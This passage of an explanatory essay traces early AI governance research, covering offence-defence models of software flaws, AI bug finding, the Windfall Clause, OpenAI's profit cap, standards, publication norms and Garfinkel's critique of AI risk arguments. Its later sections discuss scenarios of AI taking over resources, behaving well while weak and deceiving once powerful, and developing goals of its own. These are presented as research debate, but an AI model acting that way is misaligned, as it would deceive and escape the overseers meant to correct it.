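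In a model of an invasion, a defender has to guard ten places on its border and spreads its army evenly because it does not know where the attacker will strike. The attacker can usefully send at most one unit to each place, and it loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole army to one place, meets a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has two, the attacker sends one unit to each of two places and gets 1.2 through in total. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every place and nobody gets through. The two armies are equal in size in each case, but once they are large enough, the defender can stop an attack at any of the ten places.

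Something similar happens with software. A "zero day" is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Garfinkel and Dafoe supposed that a system has *N* flaws, that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and that each side searches at random. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker's expected number of zero days is:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. If the system has ten flaws and both sides make the same effort, the formula gives:

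| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once they search extensively, the defender has found almost all the flaws, and more searching removes the few that remain. The effect reverses when each side can find half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

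Despite the early rise, defenders still benefit from looking for flaws. If the attacker's effort stays at 5, raising the defender's effort from 1 to 5 cuts the expected number of zero days from 4.5 to 2.5. The attacker gains only when its own effort also grows, which could happen if both sides buy the same AI tool.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous for another reason. The formula assumes that what one side finds is unrelated to what the other finds, but if both use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If two equal searches find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has no zero days. The formula also assumes that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none are left, and that nobody adds new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern remained when they allowed for overlap and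 diminishing returns. Defenders can win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

They also described when the pattern should appear. Full defence at any one point must stop an attack there, and the attacker's overall success must depend on getting through at some point. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment, but lower levels of investment must leave some points poorly covered.

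Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100. More spending on both sides keeps favouring the attacker, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe were unsure.

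Garfinkel and Dafoe's work was more specific than the race model. *Racing to the Precipice* does not define a unit of safety, while Garfinkel and Dafoe counted soldiers, missiles and software flaws. They also listed cases where their result should fail and built on decades of work by scholars of war, so people outside the field could criticise it. Their question was narrower too, and they declined to say whether easier attacks make war more likely, which scholars dispute. Their model puts all the effort in one round. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they gave examples and calculations but did not test their model against data.

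### What happened when AI began finding flaws

The formula applies only to defenders who try to keep up with attackers. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, pointed out that many organisations don't. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Hackers have left many such organisations alone because skilled human attackers are scarce, and AI could change that. In the ten-flaw example, if the defender's effort stays at 1 while the attacker's rises from 1 to 10, the number of zero days rises from 0.9 to 9 and never starts to fall. Organisations that don't install updates are also vulnerable to publicly known flaws, which the formula leaves out.

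Other researchers have added a steady supply of new flaws to their models. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), flaws arrive like customers in a queue and leave when someone fixes or exploits them. If AI quadruples the speed at which flaws appear, attackers work and defenders respond, the usual number of open flaws stays the same, so attackers gain no early advantage and defenders gain no later one. If only the attackers use AI, the number rises sharply. A follow-up, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), treats finding flaws and patching them as separate tasks for the defender.

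That separation has turned out to be important. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argued that AI is moving the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for one version of its Firefox browser, 180 of them serious, and someone had to confirm and repair them. Suppose an AI system produces reports for free, one in ten describes a real flaw, and an expert who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report. Each real flaw then costs $1,000 on average to confirm, before anyone writes a patch. Garfinkel and Dafoe in effect assumed that a defender who finds a flaw has dealt with it.

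The best evidence so far comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview in 2026 to search their own and open-source software for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms mainly with Chinese technology companies, which could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

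The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so this is not necessarily a victory for defenders. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves without making anyone safer. The unchanged number does show that attackers did not benefit from the extra disclosures, as some people had feared they would. The formula also predicts roughly this result for software with many flaws. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 120 instead of 50, the chance that an attacker's discovery is a zero day falls only from 95% to 88%. A few months of data could easily miss a change that small.

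Mosk also found that some defensive effort moved elsewhere. Outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws did not have the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favoured firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Garfinkel and Dafoe had treated everyone who wants a flaw fixed as a single defender, which hides this kind of shift.

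The study does not test OD-scaling, because defenders received a much better tool while attackers did not. To test it, researchers would need to follow what happens as both sides gain similar tools. They would also need to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, since the same increase in effort can help either side depending on that number. Mosk could count only the flaws that companies disclosed, and could not see whether customers installed the patches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side AI helps more, and says this depends partly on who gets access to the best models. It adds that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but lack standard ways to check them, while attackers can use whatever works.

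## What policy proposals came out of the early work, and what became of them?

In 2019 and 2020, GovAI's researchers and their collaborators developed several ideas into proposals that companies, laboratories and standards committees could begin to adopt without waiting for new laws. One idea was that rivals in a race have less reason to take risks if the winner has promised to share its profits.

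### A promise to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would support people who lose their jobs to machines and spread gains that would otherwise go mainly to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues also hoped that people with a financial cushion would be less likely to demand drastic political responses to sudden change. The EA Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* credits Bostrom with the original idea.

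The clause works like an income tax, except that the brackets depend on the company's profits as a share of world output. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
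| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit. Since the top rate is 50%, it keeps at least half of every extra dollar and never has a reason to earn less.

Signing early is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching these profits and would then owe the same amount every year forever. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they valued the promise at $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave roughly $400 million that year. A rate of exactly 10% gives about $1 billion, so they seem to have used one closer to 11%.

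The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interests and courts judge a donation by what the directors could expect when they approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay from a company worth $100 million earlier that year, but when Facebook granted the options, nobody could count on them becoming so valuable.

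A company that became that rich would have an enormous incentive to escape the clause. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike imagined a signatory with annual profits of $11 trillion. He wrote that the company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the clause for a single year. That figure is too high for the schedule above, under which the company would owe about $1.7 trillion if world output were $268 trillion, but even that amount would justify very large legal fees.

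The Windfall Clause might be hard to enforce. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, warns that the usual way of calculating damages for a broken contract would probably not compensate the recipients adequately. A companion post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, considers adding stronger terms to the contract, but a court might strike these out as a penalty. The writer, a law student, recommended asking an experienced barrister.

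Investors might also avoid companies that sign the Windfall Clause. If the most public-spirited companies sign and then struggle to raise money, a less scrupulous competitor is more likely to win. In *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, a former equity analyst found the objection credible and the proposed solution confusing.

#### OpenAI's profit cap

No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI (2019) had made a similar promise nine months before the paper came out, when it created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its original non-profit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Altman justified such a limit in 2020 by saying that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and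 that no single group of investors should have that (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*).

OpenAI may have loosened its profit cap before dropping it. According to press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply it by about six in ten years. In May 2025, Altman announced in a letter that the company would replace the cap with ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the cap had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

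This is a weak reason for removing a cap, because if competition keeps profits ordinary, nobody reaches the cap and it costs investors nothing. Investors may still dislike it because part of what they pay for is the small chance of a very large return. OpenAI also needed their money, since Altman expected to require hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the restructuring had failed.

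OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If an early investor's $10 million grew a thousandfold, the investor would keep all $10 billion with ordinary shares. Under the original cap, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received the other $9 billion.

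The foundation gave up its claim to most of an immense fortune that was unlikely to materialize in exchange for about a quarter of a large existing one, some of which it can spend sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

Companies and politicians have since turned to giving the public a share of ownership. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). OpenAI has offered the American government a stake of 1% to 5% for a "Public Wealth Fund" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). If income from the shares keeps pace with profits, a 5% stake is worth more than the windfall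 clause until profits reach about 1.3% of world output, and less above that.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law under which the largest AI companies would hand over half of their stock as a one-off tax (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The shares would go into a national fund that could pay dividends to the public and support housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

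O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated the objection that governments should simply tax windfall profits, and they agreed that taxation might be better overall. They preferred to start with a windfall clause because only individual companies had to agree to it and it could send money abroad, whereas an American wealth fund would probably pay nothing to the village girl in Azerbaijan from Bostrom and colleagues' example.

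### International standards

Peter Cihon proposed governing AI across borders through existing organisations. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) suggested that experts agree on safety practices at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets common rules in areas ranging from shipping containers to data security. He worried that countries competing for AI companies would regulate them too lightly. He acknowledged that such races to the bottom are uncommon, because laws and investments change slowly, but thought the stakes in AI might overcome this inertia.

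Some standards need no enforcement, such as the common protocol a phone maker follows so that its phones can connect to everyone else's. A pollution standard does need it, because each factory bears the cost of complying while its neighbours get most of the benefit. Cihon compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to check compliance and reward it. ISO's environmental management standard shows that such a system can work. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, even though certifying a single site could cost over $100,000. Companies paid partly because the certificate improved their reputation with regulators.

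Voluntary standards can also become close to compulsory. Under World Trade Organization rules, members must base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Governments write standards into their purchasing contracts, and multinational companies require their suppliers to meet them. A company that already has to follow a strict rule in one large market may lobby for it elsewhere so that its competitors bear the same cost. The chemical company DuPont did this when it supported a global ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

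But these pressures are weakest in the laboratory. The trade rules cover products and the processes for making them, not basic research, and customers can't easily demand safe experiments from a project that has nothing to sell. Cihon therefore thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to emerge unless the AI community made a concerted effort. The laboratories most worried about such risks were "conspicuously absent" from the standards committees, and he urged them to join.

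Standards bodies have since done part of what he wanted. In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Outside auditors can certify compliance, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard requires a company to have a process for assessing risk, but it sets no level of danger at which the company must stop.

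It is hard to credit Cihon with this, since the responsible committee was already working on AI when he wrote. The clearest trace of his report is in later research. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) cites his complaint, made five years earlier, that standards work had concentrated on market efficiency and ethics. The single global system he hoped for has not appeared. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns that countries are developing divergent laws and even standards. The divergence is real, though the chamber also has an interest in the issue, since its members would save money if they had to follow only one set of rules.

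### When to publish research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the largest versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news or fake product reviews. It then released larger versions in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later.

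OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. They argued that attackers would build such a model anyway, and that defenders needed to study it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether these arguments hold outside that field. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers only if they could not have found the knowledge themselves and are capable of using it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a remedy exists and how difficult it is to put in place everywhere.

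Software does well on these tests. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of computers over the internet. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, so publication gave burglars a method long before most buildings could be protected against it. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

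Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembled locks more than software, because it can exploit social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people trust voices they recognise, and no software update can fix that. A detector might catch a fake voice, but it might also require surveillance of private calls and raise false alarms. Attackers can test their fakes against a public detector, too. When the developers of Grover, a system that generates fake news, removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

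A publication most helps attackers with a moderate level of skill and resources. A rich government may not need it, and an ordinary swindler may not understand it. What a laboratory releases affects which attackers benefit. An original idea may help a skilled team, working code helps people with less expertise, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford the computing power to train one.

OpenAI's critics argued that delaying publication was futile. To show this, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than whether someone else will publish. This is a good question for a professional body that can set a rule, but a lone laboratory that holds back while others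 publish loses credit for its work and may prevent very little harm.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is a poor test of the policy of delayed release, because the absence of misuse could mean that the delay worked, that the fear was exaggerated, or that the model was too weak to be worth abusing. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, but they reasoned from examples and did not measure harm.

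Leading companies later became much more secretive, largely for commercial reasons. From 2020 OpenAI sold access to its strongest models and kept the models themselves private. By 2025 Altman was writing that he wanted to "open source very capable models" and trusted that the good would far outweigh the bad. The field has not agreed on a common rule. Project Glasswing is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's suggestion to share some tools only with a limited group.

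### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2020, more than 80 organisations had published principles for the ethical development of AI, but a principle such as "we take safety seriously" is almost impossible to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and 57 others, including Dafoe, Leung, Flynn and Anderljung, argued that developers should make "verifiable claims", meaning statements specific enough for evidence to show that they are probably true or false. It pointed out that airline passengers rely on laws, engineering standards and inspectors rather than on an aircraft maker's publicity.

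Competitors cannot easily check each other's claims either. The report's ten recommendations include rewards for people who report bias or safety flaws, shared records of accidents, and logs that let an investigator reconstruct why a system failed. Brundage and colleagues also wanted at least one laboratory to measure precisely how much computing power a project used, so that others could learn to check such figures. They recommended public funding for academics' computing because academics could not otherwise test companies' claims about the largest systems.

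Outside audits were the most ambitious idea. An auditor under a duty of confidentiality could examine trade secrets or dangerous information and then tell the public whether the company's claims were accurate. This would answer the usual excuse for secrecy, but in 2020 there were no established methods for auditing AI. An auditor who depends on the company's fees may also hesitate to criticise it, and some important claims can't be verified at all. Brundage and colleagues recommended only that a coalition set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits, and said that private audits should not replace government regulation.

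Outside testing of AI models is now fairly common, but full audits of the companies remain rare. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, an American non-profit, test some of the strongest models, mostly by agreement with the developers. These tests can show whether a model can help with a cyber attack, but not whether the company followed its own rules while building it. To check that, an auditor needs internal records and the right to question staff.

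Laws have only partly adopted the idea of outside audits. SB 53, the California law that Ball supported, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. The European Union's voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to independent evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks, with some exceptions. In January 2026, six years after the report, Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies.

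### Influence through people

Dafoe had estimated that most of the value of governance research lay in the people it trained, so the fate of the written proposals is only a partial measure of the early work's success. Many of the early researchers now have important jobs, but it is much harder to show what would have gone differently without them.

Jade Leung went from managing projects at GovAI to OpenAI, where she led a team that worked with Dafoe's. She then became chief technology officer of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, as Dafoe told 80,000 Hours. There she has been directly responsible for technical work that the government uses to judge the risks of new models. She has also served as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a post that shows she had access to the Prime Minister but not which decisions her advice changed.

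Dafoe directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which Toby Shevlane also joined. Dafoe's team tests models for dangerous capabilities, tries to forecast when they will arise, and advises the company on regulation. He told 80,000 Hours that this work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for handling extreme risks from its most advanced models. That is a concrete result, but it rests on his own account, and the company can rewrite its own policy.

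Others went to Washington. By April 2020 Carrick Flynn worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, in line with his earlier advice to build careers near the American government. That year he and his CSET colleague Saif Khan published a paper arguing for controls on exports of chip-making equipment to China. The United States imposed broad controls in October 2022, and Khan worked on technology policy at the White House. The paper is stronger evidence of influence than a job title, because it made a specific public recommendation before the controls were imposed. But many other people in Washington wanted to restrict China's access to chips, so the timing does not prove that the paper affected the decision. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost in the Democratic primary.

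Helen Toner, who contributed to the 2018 report on malicious use and worked at CSET, had more formal power than any of them. She joined OpenAI's board and voted with the majority to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Her vote clearly influenced a major decision, but the reversal showed that legal authority can achieve little when staff and investors oppose how it is used.

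#### Does working for a company cost independence?

Dafoe gave two reasons for joining DeepMind besides the better view of its decisions. He believes that in a crisis much depends on the ideas and character of a few people, and he compared this to being "in the room" with Alexander Hamilton. He also wanted to strengthen leaders who understood the stakes, cared about safety and were competent enough to build the technology well. He thought Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had these qualities to an extreme.

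This is in tension with his view that economic and military competition forces societies to adopt new technology. If the pressure is that strong, a thoughtful chief executive may have little room to resist it. Dafoe answers that people should work where competition won't simply cancel out their efforts, and he thinks a few decisions at leading laboratories qualify. He may also be right about Hassabis and Legg, but his praise is weak evidence for outsiders because he works for them.

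Even an honest researcher may become less independent inside a company. They may need permission to publish, may own shares in the company, and may avoid criticism for fear of losing access to the people they hope to persuade. Each researcher who joins a company also leaves one fewer expert outside to check its claims. These moves began early, and O'Keefe's paper on the windfall clause already listed an OpenAI email address for him.

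Brundage was working at OpenAI when he led the report that called for outside scrutiny of AI developers, including OpenAI. But he resigned in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent.

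## How sound was the original case for the field?

The early researchers assumed that people who worked on AI years in advance could change how it turned out. Ben Garfinkel, then at FHI, questioned that assumption in late 2018 at a conference for effective altruists in London. He argued in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) that too few people had examined the reasons for giving AI priority. Leading career advisers were recommending the subject, and quite a few people had changed careers or were considering it, although only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to risks from AI and most effective altruists in surveys did not rank it first.

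### From importance to influence

Garfinkel set out an intuitive argument for working on AI. The long-run future matters most, technology will probably make it very different from the present, and AI is likely to cause some of the largest changes. Working on AI is therefore a good way to influence the future. He largely accepted the premises but thought the conclusion did not follow.

Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is hard to say what anyone could have done early on that would predictably have improved their long-term effects. Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people living today. The Englishman might have made the mills of his own time safer, but he could hardly have foreseen climate change, let alone prevented it.

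Garfinkel argued that a person needs leverage, meaning an issue that could go either way, whose result would probably last far into the future and can be recognised in advance as good or bad. In his conversation with Anderljung, he used the example of Genghis Khan. People at the time would have been right to try to stop the Mongol conquests, but the conquests also established trade networks, so nobody can easily say whether stopping them would have made the world better centuries later.

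Garfinkel returned to the problem in July 2020, when he took questions on the EA Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He pointed out that farming spread even though some evidence suggests people often preferred to hunt and gather. Groups that farmed gained an edge, and their neighbours had to copy them or lose influence, so no single group could have changed the outcome. AI might be different if one political community became so powerful that it no longer had to keep up with rivals. Values might also last longer in a world run largely by machines than they have in human societies.

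One community is most likely to pull far ahead if progress is sudden and concentrated in one place. A reader suggested that the comparison with farming and industry holds only to the extent that AI progresses slowly, and Garfinkel agreed. This creates a difficulty for anyone who expects gradual change, which gives people more time to notice problems but makes it less likely that a few people acting early can steer the result.

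Readers of Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* on the EA Forum offered two other reasons why AI might be different. One observed that nobody would have got far with a triangular wheel, whereas many different kinds of AI could become powerful. If switching between them is hard, an early choice may last. Another reader thought there was a serious chance that an AI accident would kill everyone, and could think of nothing comparable in the industrial revolution. That is the better reply, because extinction is permanent and most people can already judge that it would be bad. But it works only if such an accident is plausible and people can do something about it now.

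### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel then examined three more specific reasons for working on AI. One was that competition over AI might lead to a war between great powers. He found this plausible, but so badly under-researched that nobody could know whether AI would make the world less stable. He added, calling the thought "somewhat callous", that a mid-sized war might not have a big effect on the long-run future. This objection matters only to longtermists, since anyone who cares about people alive today has reason enough to prevent a war.

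Another argument for the field was that early decisions about AI might become permanent. Some compared them to the American constitution or the outcome of the Second World War, which they thought had shaped everything afterwards. Garfinkel replied that he had found few things that had lasted even for hundreds of years, apart from the major religions, which have survived for thousands. People would also have to guess which arrangements would still be good in a world that had changed beyond recognition.

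Garfinkel spent the most time on accidents, the subject of *Superintelligence*. In the standard story, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Someone gives it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to pursue that goal. Garfinkel thought the published case for this risk consisted mostly of Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces. It relied on abstract ideas such as "optimisation power", and most of it predated the rise of deep learning. Many AI researchers who encountered a short version of the argument found it implausible, and he thought the field should take their reaction seriously.

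The story also fitted poorly with how engineers train AI. They usually choose a goal or source of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it learns. A system also does not need a precise definition of what people want. Engineers cannot write down exactly how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, but they have trained machines to do both.

Garfinkel later gave the example of a cleaning robot trained only to minimise dust. Its developers would see that this was a bad idea long before the robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it learned to operate a doorknob. A catastrophe would require two things that Garfinkel doubted: a training method that looked promising would have to produce murderous systems, and nobody could notice anything seriously wrong until it had.

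A reader objected that a system might behave well while it is weak and change once it is powerful, and that no test can reproduce the situation of being the most powerful agent on earth. Garfinkel answered that if a training method encouraged deception, he would expect people to see failed or harmless attempts first. His answer assumes that progress is gradual and that developers train many systems of middling ability over several years. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%, while Toby Ord put it at roughly 10%. Garfinkel thought even the lower figure justified a lot of work.

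Some readers thought Garfinkel had misread the older texts. One argued that the paperclip story was meant to illustrate that a very intelligent machine need not share human values, not to predict how engineers would build AI. Bostrom also supposed that the machine would become superintelligent by improving itself, so it would already have been pursuing some goal while it improved. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't address Garfinkel's point that developers would have many chances to correct the goal along the way.

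### How the reasons for concern changed

In the talk, Garfinkel warned of what he called "justification drift". If people's interest in AI stays the same while their reasons for it keep changing, they may be looking for arguments to support a conclusion they have already reached. He admitted that his own reasons had shifted from accidents towards instability. He had also met technical researchers who had once worried about an intelligence explosion and now worried about catastrophic accidents for reasons that did not depend on one.

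He described the change more fully in the conversation with Anderljung. The transcript appeared in July 2020, but they probably spoke that spring, since Anderljung did not yet know whether research fellows could come to Oxford in the summer. Anderljung and Garfinkel said that many people had moved away from the idea that advanced AI would arrive within days or weeks, and had also begun to worry about outcomes that involved no accident. If machines did nearly all the work, including governing, rulers might have less reason to respect the will of the people.

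Garfinkel compared this to the adoption of agriculture, which brought disease, hierarchy and slavery on a massive scale without anyone planning them. He called the time of his talk "kind of a low point" because people had changed their reasons but published little about the new ones beyond some blog posts.

People who followed the debate disagreed about how much anyone had changed their mind. Garfinkel remembered a time when sudden progress seemed likely and some people wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful, though he conceded that his memory might be exaggerated. A forum member who had followed the debate since mid-2016 recalled that the main views were already visible that year, and that by summer 2017 people at leading organisations were saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. In this member's account, few individuals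 had changed their views in a major way, but newcomers with different views had joined them. A third person's memory matched Garfinkel's.

Some of the newer reasons were in print before the talk. Dafoe's agenda, published that August, listed great-power war and competition eroding values among its four sources of catastrophe. Paul Christiano had published a post arguing against a very fast transition in February 2018. Garfinkel's complaint is more convincing if it means that nobody had yet argued for these reasons at length.

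People should drop weak arguments when they find better ones, so a change of reasons is not necessarily a bad sign. But Garfinkel was uneasy about why this change took so long. The arguments for gradual progress could have been made in the mid-2000s, and some were, including critiques by Robin Hanson and Katja Grace. Since little new evidence had arrived in between, he concluded that people had been wrong either to believe in a sudden leap or to give up that belief. He suspected that too many of them had deferred to one another.

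### Accident, misuse and structure

A few months after the talk, Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, a Yale doctoral student and GovAI affiliate, named and defined the newer concerns in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019). They observed that analysts usually sorted the risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system's failure or a person's abuse of it. Analysts who take a structural perspective examine earlier causes, namely how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect what people do with AI.

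| Type of risk | What causes the harm | Example | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | An AI system behaves in a way nobody intended | A self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes | Better engineering |
| Misuse | Someone uses AI unethically, often out of malice | A propagandist spreads a realistic fake video | Limits on access, or punishment |
| Structural | AI puts pressure on people to make risky choices | A country that fears losing its nuclear deterrent escalates a crisis | Rules or agreements that bind all competitors |

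In the nuclear example, a country might strike early in a crisis because it fears that AI has helped a rival find its missiles and submarines. This could happen even if everyone were competent and wanted only to defend themselves, and the fighting might not involve AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to the European railways of 1914. According to a prominent but disputed theory, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start the First World War even though the trains ran as intended.

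They suggested distinguishing structural risks from the others by asking whether a change in one person's behaviour would have made much difference. If an avalanche is ready to fall, asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off.

Real cases can belong to more than one category. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash was an accident, but these pressures were a structural cause of it.

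The three categories are therefore more useful for asking questions about a danger than for classifying it. The structural category is also the easiest to apply too broadly, because nearly every harm involves incentives. A structural explanation is useful only if it identifies a particular pressure and suggests how people could relieve it, as the one about Uber does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more historians and social scientists to do this work. They also admitted that nobody yet knew how plausible the nuclear scenario was.

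### The works that filled the gap

Garfinkel told Anderljung that the published case had improved since his talk, and he mentioned several works:

- *Reframing Superintelligence*, by Eric Drexler of FHI, gave a very different picture from Bostrom's of how AI would progress and where the risks lay.
- Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* described a bad outcome that could follow even a slow, gradual transition. Garfinkel could not tell whether Christiano meant an active disaster or a lost opportunity, or why the outcome was likely.
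- A 2019 paper from MIRI discussed learned optimisation, or "mesa-optimisation", in which a system that people train for one purpose develops a goal-seeking process of its own. This had become one of MIRI's main reasons for concern and was not in *Superintelligence*. According to Garfinkel, the paper argued that the phenomenon might occur but did not go on to argue that it could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe.

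Garfinkel was still uncomfortable with putting a lot of work into an area whose justifications were "short blog posts", and readers often disagreed about what a given post was claiming. He knew of no long account of structural risk, though Dafoe was thinking about it a great deal. There was also little writing on whether AI systems might one day have moral status, meaning their interests would matter for their own sake, and whether longtermists should prioritize that question.

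Longer arguments appeared later. Joe Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* divided the argument into separate premises, so a critic could say which one was wrong. Garfinkel reviewed the paper, and the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* lists both the paper and his review among his recommended reading.

### The case for exploring anyway

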